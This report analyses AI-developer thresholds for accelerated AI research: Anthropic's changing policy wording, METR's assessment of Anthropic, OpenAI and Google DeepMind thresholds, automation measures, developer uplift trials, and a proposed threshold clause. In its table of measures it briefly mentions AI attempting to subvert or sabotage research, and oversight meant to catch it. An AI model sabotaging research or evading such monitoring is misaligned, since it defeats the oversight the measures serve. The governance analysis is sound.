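Anthropic illustrates its own threshold with a hypothetical normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power to train their models, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful. Together these have the same effect as nine times the computing power. Researchers call this combined quantity "effective compute".

Two normal years would multiply effective compute by 9 × 9, or 81. Doubling the rate of progress therefore means an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold one.

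If training compute still only triples, algorithms must improve by the remaining factor of 27. That is 3 × 3 × 3, or three years of normal algorithmic progress in one year. Doubling the overall rate therefore requires tripling the rate of algorithmic progress.

More generally,

multiple for algorithms = m + (m − 1) × c/a

where m is the multiple for overall progress, and c and a are the logarithms of the normal yearly growth in computing power and in algorithmic efficiency. In Anthropic's example c equals a, so doubling overall progress requires a multiple of three. If algorithms normally improved ninefold a year, a would be twice c and the multiple would be 2.5. The same threshold is harder to reach for a developer whose past progress came mostly from buying more chips.

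### How Anthropic's wording changed

In October 2024, alongside the entry-level test, Anthropic added a test for "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Its May 2025 policy defined this as one year's growth in effective compute that would have taken two years at the 2018–2024 average rate. Anthropic put that average at roughly 35-fold a year, so the threshold was an increase of about 1,000-fold in one year.

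This wording was precise but hard to apply. Nobody can measure effective compute directly, so a developer has to estimate how much more computing power an older method would need to match a new model, and the older method might never match it. The term can also confuse people. METR and its partners defined a "3X acceleration" by the growth of effective compute in their pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, but saw signs that some participants had understood it differently.

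Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the technical term. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if a model could achieve in one year what had taken two years at the 2018–2024 pace. Readers then pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. In Cotra's simple model, doubling researchers' productivity makes algorithms improve only 1.4 times as fast. With Anthropic's example figures, overall progress would then be only about 1.2 times as fast.

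In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified that capabilities had to improve twice as fast as a baseline, which it changed from the historical rate to the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". It also required that automation had plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling.

The new baseline created another problem, because it meant Version 3.1 could count steady progress as a dramatic acceleration. If something like a shortage of chips would otherwise have halved the rate of progress, AI could double that lower rate and only keep progress at its old pace.

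Version 3.4, which took effect in July, therefore uses both baselines. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help, and also twice the fastest rate it observed over at least three model generations before AI contributed significantly. The increase must also make further acceleration "likely", whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could" follow. Anthropic explains that if AI were merely offsetting a slowdown, there might be a strong argument that progress would continue at the same rate.

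### Comparing the present with the past or with a world without AI

The invented cases below show how the two baselines differ. Rates are in index points per year, and the old rate is also the fastest rate before AI contributed.

| Case | Old rate | Rate now | Rate expected now without AI | Multiple of old rate | Multiple of rate without AI | Is progress fast enough for version 3.1? | For version 3.4? |
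|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI offsets a slowdown | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Faster growth in computing power does most of the work | 10 | 20 | 16 | 2 | 1.25 | No | No |
| AI doubles a steady rate | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

Outsiders can check a historical baseline against old test results. But with that baseline alone, the second case would count as a doubling, even though AI added only a quarter to the rate. Comparing the present with a world without AI isolates AI's contribution, but nobody can observe that world, so the developer has to estimate how fast its researchers would now be working without AI. This is as difficult as it was in the productivity surveys.

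Whether the first case should count depends on what the threshold is for. If the worry is that progress will move too fast for governments and safety teams, Anthropic is right to leave the case out, because those groups have as much time as before. But AI is responsible for half of the progress in that case, so people may already understand much less of the research than they used to. Progress could also accelerate sharply before anyone had prepared the safeguards, if new chip factories ended the slowdown and AI kept doubling the rate.

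The historical baseline also needs an end date. If it includes a period when AI was already speeding up research, the baseline rate will be too high and the threshold too strict. Using the fastest past rate makes the threshold stricter still, because the period of fastest progress may include a one-time gain, such as the arrival of reasoning models.

### The thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

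In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the "Critical" level is above the "High" level, which compares AI with a research assistant. A model reaches "Critical" either by working as a superhuman research scientist or by producing a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and gives twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example.

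| Developer | Measure of progress | Baseline | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Overall AI capabilities | The rate expected without AI, and the fastest past rate | 2 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Time taken for one generation of improvement | 2024 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI progress, with no particular measure | 2020–2024 | About 2 |

OpenAI's multiple of five is far more demanding than it looks. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, five times that rate would multiply it by 9 to the power of 5, or about 59,000, in a year. The time between model generations is easy to measure, but OpenAI has to judge how much improvement counts as a generation. It also requires the pace to last for months, which helps prevent one unusually good release from meeting the threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to Anthropic's but doesn't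 name a measure, so two careful assessors could reach different conclusions about the same models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold is the only one of the three that outsiders have examined using extensive company data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

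METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence was AECI scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

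When METR included models from all developers, the multiple fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the figure of 1.9 too high. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would be a reason to trust the 1.9.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He writes that with only public models, someone could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the rate had otherwise stayed the same. The internal models make that explanation hard to defend. An outsider who relied on released models would therefore have weaker evidence than the company, and would get it later.

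METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current increase, while other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Progress had roughly doubled even though AI was still a long way from replacing the staff. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

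The 80% figure matters under version 3.4. If progress used to run at a rate of 1 and now runs at 2, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2. The actual rate is only 1.67 times that, so Anthropic would have doubled its historical rate but not the rate it could expect without AI. If AI's share stayed at 80%, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to meet both conditions. That is within the range METR considered possible, but above its central estimate.

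Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the same report that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Her reading is reasonable if AI caused nearly all of the increase, or if "double" allows for rounding. The public evidence is too imprecise to decide between the two readings.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most for attribution. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

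Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities research, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check could have helped determine whether automation was the cause of faster progress, because moving chips from safety to capabilities research could speed up progress without any automation.

The result surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

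### The August risk report and the November announcement

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

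Both descriptions were accurate, but a reader of the public version could have taken the figure to be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.9. A company can avoid this by publishing its estimate and its range, as well as which side of the threshold the estimate falls on. METR thought the models of 15 July might already have crossed the threshold, but it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low. So even a correctly measured doubling would not have shown that the models were dangerous then.

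Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that in early November Anthropic added text about AI safety to the prospectus for its planned share sale. Cotra quotes the company as saying it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

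The wording allows this, because version 3.4 applies if Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubling. Including expectations gives people more time to prepare, since a company can act before the faster models exist. But a forecast is harder to check than a test score, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts along with other evidence. Another company with the same data could expect slower progress and announce nothing.

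### Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up

In October, a few weeks before METR published its findings, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

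Both findings can be true. Anthropic may have automated more of its research, or chosen work that AI speeds up more. METR's lower multiple for all developers combined may reflect slower acceleration at other developers, but there are other possible explanations. The companies also used different indices, and Google DeepMind assessed itself while METR assessed Anthropic.

Google DeepMind's explanation of Gemini 4 Argon also shows why the causes of progress need to be tracked as it happens. If the next few models stay above the trend, the company will have to decide whether computing power or AI researchers were responsible, and computing power will probably have grown in the meantime. A record of how much computing power each project used would make that decision much easier.

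Looking only at who writes the code would have put both companies in much the same position. A threshold on the rate of progress separates them, which is a good reason to have one. But a fair comparison would need someone to run the same tests on both companies' models, including unreleased ones, and calculate both slopes the same way.

### How much faster researchers have to work

Doubling the rate of AI progress requires much more than doubling what researchers produce. Kwa estimates that doubling the research speed-up would take a researcher uplift of about 3.5, while Cotra infers that doubling overall progress would now take an uplift of about 10.

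Kwa uses a formula suggested by Greenblatt:

research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stays the same, a twofold speed-up requires an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. Cotra gives labour and computing power equal weight, which raises the required uplift to four. The choice of exponents therefore explains little of the gap.

Most of the difference comes from what has to double. Kwa doubles the pace of research, while Cotra doubles the rate at which models improve, which also depends on the size of training runs. Faster researchers do not make training runs grow faster, so algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to compensate. Cotra puts the factor at about 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. Squaring the wider range gives an uplift of 4 to 9. Even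 with Greenblatt's exponents, making algorithms improve three times as fast would take an uplift of about 7.4.

Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, while the number of human researchers keeps growing at about its old rate. AI therefore has to provide more and more help to maintain the new pace, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 after several months of faster progress. This is more like giving each researcher ten days to work for every day that passes in the outside world than giving each one ten assistants, who would get in one another's way.

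Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. It is close to the roughly 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff reported informally, but people who use AI often overestimate how much it helps, so the staff reports support the estimate only weakly.

Anthropic's threshold is about overall progress, so Cotra's calculation fits it better. With Anthropic's example figures, Kwa's uplift of 3.5 would make overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast. A company that used the wrong conversion could predict that it would cross its threshold much earlier than it actually would.

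The required uplift rises steeply with the multiple. The table assumes that computing power and algorithms contributed equally to past progress, that computing power keeps growing at its old rate, and that labour and computing power matter equally for research. It leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

| How many times faster overall progress must be | How many times faster algorithms must improve | Researcher uplift needed |
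|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |
| 5 | 9 | 81 |

A threshold of 1.5 would be reached at an uplift of four, and OpenAI's multiple of five would require an uplift of 81. The table also shows that METR's range for overall progress, 1.3 to 3 times as fast, is too wide to give a precise estimate of the researchers' uplift, which could be anywhere from 2.6 to 25.

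### Whether the threshold would trigger in time

Of the three kinds of definition, a rate of progress comes closest to the danger that developers worry about. It does not go out of date when researchers stop writing code, and counting extra lines of code cannot inflate it. It would also register AI that made discoveries by methods unlike human research, which a task list could miss.

The main objection to a threshold based on the rate of progress is that it triggers late. METR could date the faster progress from October 2025, but it published its estimate thirteen months later. By then Anthropic had made progress that would have taken about two years at the old rate. Better access could shorten the delay, but an analyst would still need several new models to tell a change in slope from one good release. Benchmarks are also saturating, which could make progress seem to slow while it is speeding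 up.

Scarce computing power also delays reaching the threshold. Suppose AI took over all of the hypothetical research team's work except designing experiments, so that each person produced five times as much. If every team at a company did the same, algorithms would improve about 2.2 times as fast and overall progress would be about 1.6 times as fast. AI would be doing most of the old job, but the company would still be below a threshold of twice the original rate of progress because it lacked the chips to test all its ideas.

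That situation could change quickly. According to Rijo, Anthropic has $895.4 billion in commitments for computing power. If a company has already automated most of its research, a large delivery of chips could speed up progress almost at once, and building the safeguards might take much longer than switching on the data centre.

More computing power could also speed up research without bringing it closer to a threshold that counts only AI's contribution. Kwa considers a case in which computing power grows eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.52, which would double the speed of research by itself. With the extra computing power, research would go 2 × 8^0.45, or about 5.1, times as fast, but a twofold threshold for AI's contribution would only just be met. The models might not improve five times as fast, because some of the extra speed would go into finding harder ideas.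 But governments and safety teams would still have much less time than a multiple of two suggests.

These delays are less serious if preparations start at a lower multiple. When progress reaches 1.5 times the old rate, a company could begin work on the security it would need at 2 times. It could also publish its estimate of researcher uplift, which can rise even while a shortage of chips holds back the rate of progress.

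## Judging whether a threshold has been crossed, and updating it

Readers of METR's November assessment disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, partly because nobody had settled beforehand how to treat an estimate of "about twice". A judge can prevent some of these disputes by writing down, before seeing any results, the threshold's exact wording, the baseline, the result that would count as a crossing, and who will decide if the evidence conflicts. The judge then gathers several kinds of evidence and records what each could miss.

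The two camps that Toner and colleagues describe can each fit new evidence to their own view, so it matters that they agree early on what result would be decisive. Neither camp can then easily explain away a result that it had said would change its mind.

People who write commercial contracts have faced similar problems for decades. Many contracts raise a payment in line with a published price index. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Escalation Guide for Contracting Parties* warns against referring to an index "as of September 30", which could mean the August figure (the latest available that day), the September figure or even October's. "The developer's most capable model as of 30 September" is also ambiguous, because it could mean a model on sale that day or one that only staff were using.

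The Bureau also advises naming the base month instead of copying its index value into the contract, because the value may change later. Capability indices have the same problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index fits all its scores at once, so adding a benchmark can change the scores of old models. A threshold should therefore be defined as "twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, calculated with the latest version of the index" and not as "30 points a year".

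### Fourteen measures and what a changing job does to them

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues at the research institute GovAI and the University of Oxford proposed 14 measures of automated AI research and its effects. One would track how researchers divide their time, using software that classifies the activity on their screens. The results would provide the dated record of working hours that a fixed-task definition needs.

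Chan and colleagues would treat a shift from research tasks to directing and reviewing AI as strong evidence of automation. The hypothetical research team made that shift, going from spending no time on directing and checking to spending 40%. But that figure would fall if other agents took over the checking, even though automation had increased, and it would also fall if people simply stopped checking. To tell these cases apart, a judge would need to know how many errors were getting through.

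Another measure is capital's share of research spending, which is spending on computing divided by the total. Suppose a company spends $400 million on computing and $100 million on staff, a share of 80%. A larger training run that raised computing costs to $900 million would raise the share to 90% without automating anything. If AI instead made the staff so valuable that the company doubled their pay, the share would fall to 67% even though AI was doing more of the work. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation.

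Nine of the other measures have similar weaknesses:

| Measure | What it adds | How a changing job distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Early evidence of what AI could automate | The tests may cover work that people no longer do |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results | People may lose skills they no longer use |
| Staff surveys | A cheap comparison between safety teams and others | Staff may forget tasks that AI took over, and nobody may ask about new ones |
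| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Evidence about choices such as launching a training run | A person may still sign off a decision that AI has in effect made |
| Defects in AI's output | A count of errors that got past reviewers | People who no longer write code may notice fewer defects |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Evidence from real work as well as tests | If AI does the monitoring, the count depends on what it can recognise |
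| Number and seniority of researchers | Records that companies already keep | A company may keep its staff because of one task AI cannot do |
| How a company divides its computing power | How heavily staff use AI agents | Staff may run agents on work they would otherwise have skipped |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | The company's official limits on AI | Approval may become a formality as requests multiply |

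The remaining three measures depend less on how researchers spend their day. They track how much the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls each year, how often a company's oversight catches AI that testers have told to sabotage research, and how often AI misbehaves in tests.

Measures of AI use need particular care if staff know that managers are monitoring their use. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reports that Amazon found that using more tokens (the small units of text that AI models process) did not mean more output, and scrapped a leaderboard of its staff's token use.

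Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures record automation only after it has happened. These measures could also miss the most important step in automation. If people still did only one essential task, such as setting the research direction, handing that task to AI would barely change the measures but could speed up progress dramatically.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, object that nobody has said what value of these measures would be too high. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on automation, but neither has proposed levels that would trigger limits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest testing people's understanding instead. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, such as a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it without letting them use AI, much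 as examiners question a doctoral student. Together, the staff would need to understand the design and the code's behaviour thoroughly, but nobody would have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour. If they failed, work on that part would stop until they had fixed the problem.

A comprehension audit stays meaningful when the researcher's job changes, because it does not depend on who wrote the code. But it measures oversight rather than automation, so a team whose agents did nearly everything could pass, and a careless team that wrote its own code could fail. The audit is therefore best used to decide what a company must do after crossing a threshold.

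### Measuring work without AI while people will still do it

The best way to measure how much AI helps is to compare similar work done with and without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial METR ran in early 2025 with 16 developers, who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each on average. Because they described each task before METR randomly allowed or barred AI for it, they could not make AI look better by writing more code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

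For a task that would take an hour without AI, the developers expected AI to cut the time to about 46 minutes. After the trial, they thought it had cut the time by 20%, to 48 minutes, but it had actually increased it by 19%, to about 71 minutes. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings than the developers had.

METR's 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, puts the average slowdown between 10% and 20% but finds so much variation that the data are compatible with large speed-ups as well as large slowdowns. The developers were using models from early 2025 on large projects they knew extremely well, so the trial is weak evidence about current models. It still shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them.

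METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers were 18% faster with AI (confidence interval: 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new developers were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). By February 2026 METR no longer trusted the method, mainly because people were avoiding work without AI. One developer admitted leaving out tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

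Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Five take ten hours each without AI and two hours each with it, and the other five take two hours each either way. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts 60 hours to 20, a threefold speed-up. If the developer enters only the second five into the trial, the measured speed-up will be zero.

Timing had also become unreliable, because developers worked on something else while an agent was running. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that give everyone the same task. It has also considered assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it, but expects even more people to refuse.

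Such trials will probably keep getting more expensive. METR points out that working without AI takes more extra effort as AI improves. In its survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month, although METR considers this weak evidence.

People may also get worse at working without AI. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment in which using AI while learning a new programming library impaired developers' ability to understand, read and debug code. Suppose a task took ten hours in 2024 and takes four with AI, a speed-up of 2.5. If a researcher who is out of practice now needs 14 hours without AI, a new trial would find a speed-up of 3.5. The trial would correctly measure how much the researcher depends on AI but overstate how much faster the work is than in 2024.

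A developer therefore needs to measure work done without AI before it has to judge whether a threshold has been crossed. It could draw a random sample of this year's tasks, pay staff well to do them unaided, and keep the times, the finished work and reviewers' ratings of its quality. When a new model arrived, the developer would only need to repeat the AI-assisted work. The sample would eventually go out of date, but the developer couldn't recreate it later.

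### How statisticians replace a basket

Re-basing a threshold means replacing an outdated task list or baseline with a current one by a stated procedure. Statistical agencies do much the same when they update the basket of goods behind a consumer price index. (They use "rebasing" for a smaller change, the choice of which year to set at 100.)

Statisticians usually price both baskets for the same period. Suppose the index stands at 120 in December with the old basket. They set the new basket's December cost equal to 120. If the new basket costs 1% more in January, the index rises to 121.2. The December overlap links the two series, so the index does not jump just because the basket changed.

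When a list of occupations is revised, one old occupation may become several new ones, so linking the old and new figures requires a different method. Statisticians can classify the same sample of workers under both lists. If 60 out of 100 people in an old category belong in one new category and 40 in another, they can use those proportions to compare figures from before and after the change.

Updating too rarely leaves a measure out of date, but updating too often can introduce errors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Weight (wait) up! Increasing the Relevance of Consumer Price Index Weights* (2023) explains that the US index had new spending weights every ten years until 2002, then every two years, and every year from 2023. Petrol's share of spending fell from 3.37% in 2019 to 2.57% in 2020, a drop that the two-year average of 2.98% only partly reflected. Very frequent updates can cause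 an error called chain drift, in which prices that jump and then fall back leave the index at the wrong level. Similarly, if a task list were revised every month, a rush before a big training run could be recorded as a lasting change in the job.

According to its *2023 CPI Weight Information*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced in May 2022 that it would update the CPI weights annually, about nine months before it published the first index that used the annual updates. It also calculated that annual updates would have lowered measured inflation by 0.031 percentage points a year between 2002 and 2020. Similarly, an AI developer proposing a new threshold could publish the date on which that threshold would have been crossed.

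Even annual updates use spending data that are about two years old on average. A two-year lag would be too long for AI research, where the work can change within one summer, as it did at OpenAI. A yearly task list should therefore use time records from the last few months.

### Replacing a task list without cancelling a trigger

Suppose a developer must have safeguards in place once AI can do half the tasks on its 2024 list. AI passed that mark in 2025. The developer then writes a 2026 list, which leaves out tasks that no longer exist and adds new ones such as checking agents. In the same quarter, AI scores 85% on the old list and 30% on the new one.

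If the developer simply switched lists, its next report would give a score of 30%. That is below half, so the safeguards would no longer be compulsory, even though AI was just as capable as before.

The developer should publish the scores on the two lists separately. The 2024 score shows how much of the old work AI can do, and the 2026 score shows how much of the current work it can do. Linking the lists like price baskets could produce impossible scores. The developer would multiply scores on the new list by 85/30, or about 2.83, so that the two lists agreed in the overlap quarter. A score of 36% on the new list would then become 102%, but AI cannot do more than all the tasks. Linking works for prices because the level of a price index has no meaning by itself.

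Under a no-reset rule, once AI has met a threshold, no change of list, index or baseline can end the duties that followed. Only a separate finding that the danger has passed can end them. Rent contracts can contain a similar protection, called a floor. *Writing an escalation contract using the Consumer Price Index* (Crawford and Stewart, 2012) advises landlords and tenants to decide in advance whether the rent should go down if the index does.

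The no-reset rule does not cover a threshold that AI has nearly met. If AI scored 45% on the old list and 15% on the new one, switching lists would take the developer from five points below the threshold to 35. Both lists therefore need to count for a time, and crossing the threshold on either one should trigger the duties. METR already publishes results from two versions of its time-horizon tests side by side, which lets readers see how changing the test affected the scores.

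The threshold also needs a plan for what happens if its test becomes unavailable or saturates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics tells people writing contracts tied to its indexes to name a replacement index in advance, and suggests the next broader index as a default. A developer could likewise name a reserve benchmark to use once models score above 90% on the main one.

### A specimen clause

A threshold can combine an early-warning task list, a removal test and a rate of progress. Here is one possible wording:

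1. Every quarter, outside testers will try the developer's most capable model, released or not, on the January 2025 task list. The developer must start preparing safeguards if AI succeeds at nine out of ten examples of tasks that filled at least half of researchers' time in that month. People may give instructions at the start and check the result at the end, but may not help in between.
2. Every six months, testers will choose 20 research questions at random from the developer's plans. AI agents will work on them for eight weeks without people, and teams of people with AI will work on the same questions. The safeguards must be in place if reviewers, who do not know which results are which, judge that the agents made at least half as much progress.
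3. The developer must start preparing safeguards if its models' scores on a named index rise 1.5 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and must have them in place at twice that rate. In both cases AI must have caused at least half of the increase.
4. Every January the developer will publish a new task list. Testers will use the old and new lists together for at least a year, and either can trigger preparations. No change of list, index or baseline can cancel a duty that has already begun.
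5. An independent panel will rule within 30 days. If the evidence conflicts, preparations must start unless the developer can show that they are unnecessary. The panel will require the safeguards themselves if it thinks a crossing more likely than not.

Suppose every team in a company works like the hypothetical research team. The new list in the table describes that team's work after it handed coding and monitoring to AI. The rates of progress again assume that computing power and algorithms contribute equally.

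| What AI does | Score on January 2025 list | Score on new list | Does AI pass the removal test? | Rate of progress | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and monitoring | 70% | 0% | Probably not | 1.2 times | Start preparing |
| Everything except designing experiments | 80% | 60% | Probably not | 1.6 times | Start preparing |
| Everything, but it designs experiments less well than people | 80% | 60% | Possibly | At least 1.6 times | Safeguards in place if AI passes the removal test |

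Without the fourth provision, the company could change the 70% in the first row to 0% by changing lists. The last two rows have the same task scores because AI still scores below the pass mark for designing experiments. But agents that design mediocre experiments can keep a project going without people, and only the removal test would detect this.

The panel would still have to use judgement, because the score depends on how the team spends the 20 hours per project it takes to direct and check its agents. AI scores 70% if that time goes on instructions and final checks, but might score nothing if people regularly step in halfway through, so the company would need to log each intervention.

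The removal test has a similar difficulty. Agents could look independent for eight weeks if someone had already designed their experiments, so the clause has them start from a research question. Even then, reviewers could disagree about what counts as half as much progress when one team has a modest result and the other has learned that a promising idea does not work. The panel would also have to estimate how much of any acceleration AI had caused, and METR could only guess at this even after months of access to Anthropic's data.

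### Who decides

The clause gives the ruling to outsiders because the developer has a stake in it. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that its earlier policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a higher level, since doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic responded by making the consequences milder. A panel would instead allow the consequences to stay strong, because the company that bears them would not make the declaration.

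Businesses trust official price indexes in contracts in part because neither side can manipulate them. AI developers, however, often calculate their own indexes and decide what outsiders may read. Anthropic argued in February that no well-established organisations existed to review its risk reports more widely. GovAI replied that a promise to work with such organisations would encourage people to create them. METR has since shown that outsiders can take the measurements, but it still depends on developers for access. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal that could reduce this dependence. Governments would license private bodies to check developers and require developers to submit to the checks.

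Some apparent conflicts in the evidence disappear once the panel checks what each measure covers. The hypothetical team's score of 70% and its company's rate of progress of 1.2 times the baseline are both correct, because the score covers the old tasks and the rate covers the improvement of models. Two indices would conflict if one put the rate of progress at 1.3 times the baseline and the other put it at 2.2 times.

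Always acting on the most worrying result would cause too many false alarms. If a panel had five independent measures, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 41% chance of at least one. That is acceptable if a false alarm leads to a few months of preparation, but a developer asked to restrict its best model can reasonably expect stronger evidence. The developer should also be able to appeal, as staff could in a comprehension audit. Preparations should continue during the appeal, or a developer could delay them for months by contesting every ruling.

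### Flexible wording and the risk of moving the line

A precisely worded threshold can miss the danger it was meant to catch. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion people worry about. A task list from 2025 could lead a company to prepare for a risk that had since taken another form. GovAI adds that safety policies have to evolve, and that it is better for a company to admit a commitment no longer works than to keep one it will not follow.

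But a developer feels the most pressure to change a threshold when it is about to cross that threshold, and outsiders cannot easily tell a correction from an excuse. GovAI notes that Anthropic's February rewrite made some people trust the company less, and worries that other companies will use it to justify weakening their own promises. Even a sensible revision can look suspicious. Anthropic's July wording, for example, fixed a real flaw but also made the threshold harder to meet, and four months later the company announced that it had met it.

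It is better to allow flexibility in the tests and keep the duties and the choice of judge fixed. A developer could make a threshold stricter at any time, but a change that made it harder to cross would take effect only after a year's notice. Suppose AI scores 45% and the developer wants to raise the threshold from 50% to 60%. The old threshold would apply for another 12 months, and if AI reached 50% in that time, preparations would start and would continue under the no-reset rule. If the old wording proved badly wrong, the panel could suspend the duties early if it published its reasons and the score under both versions.
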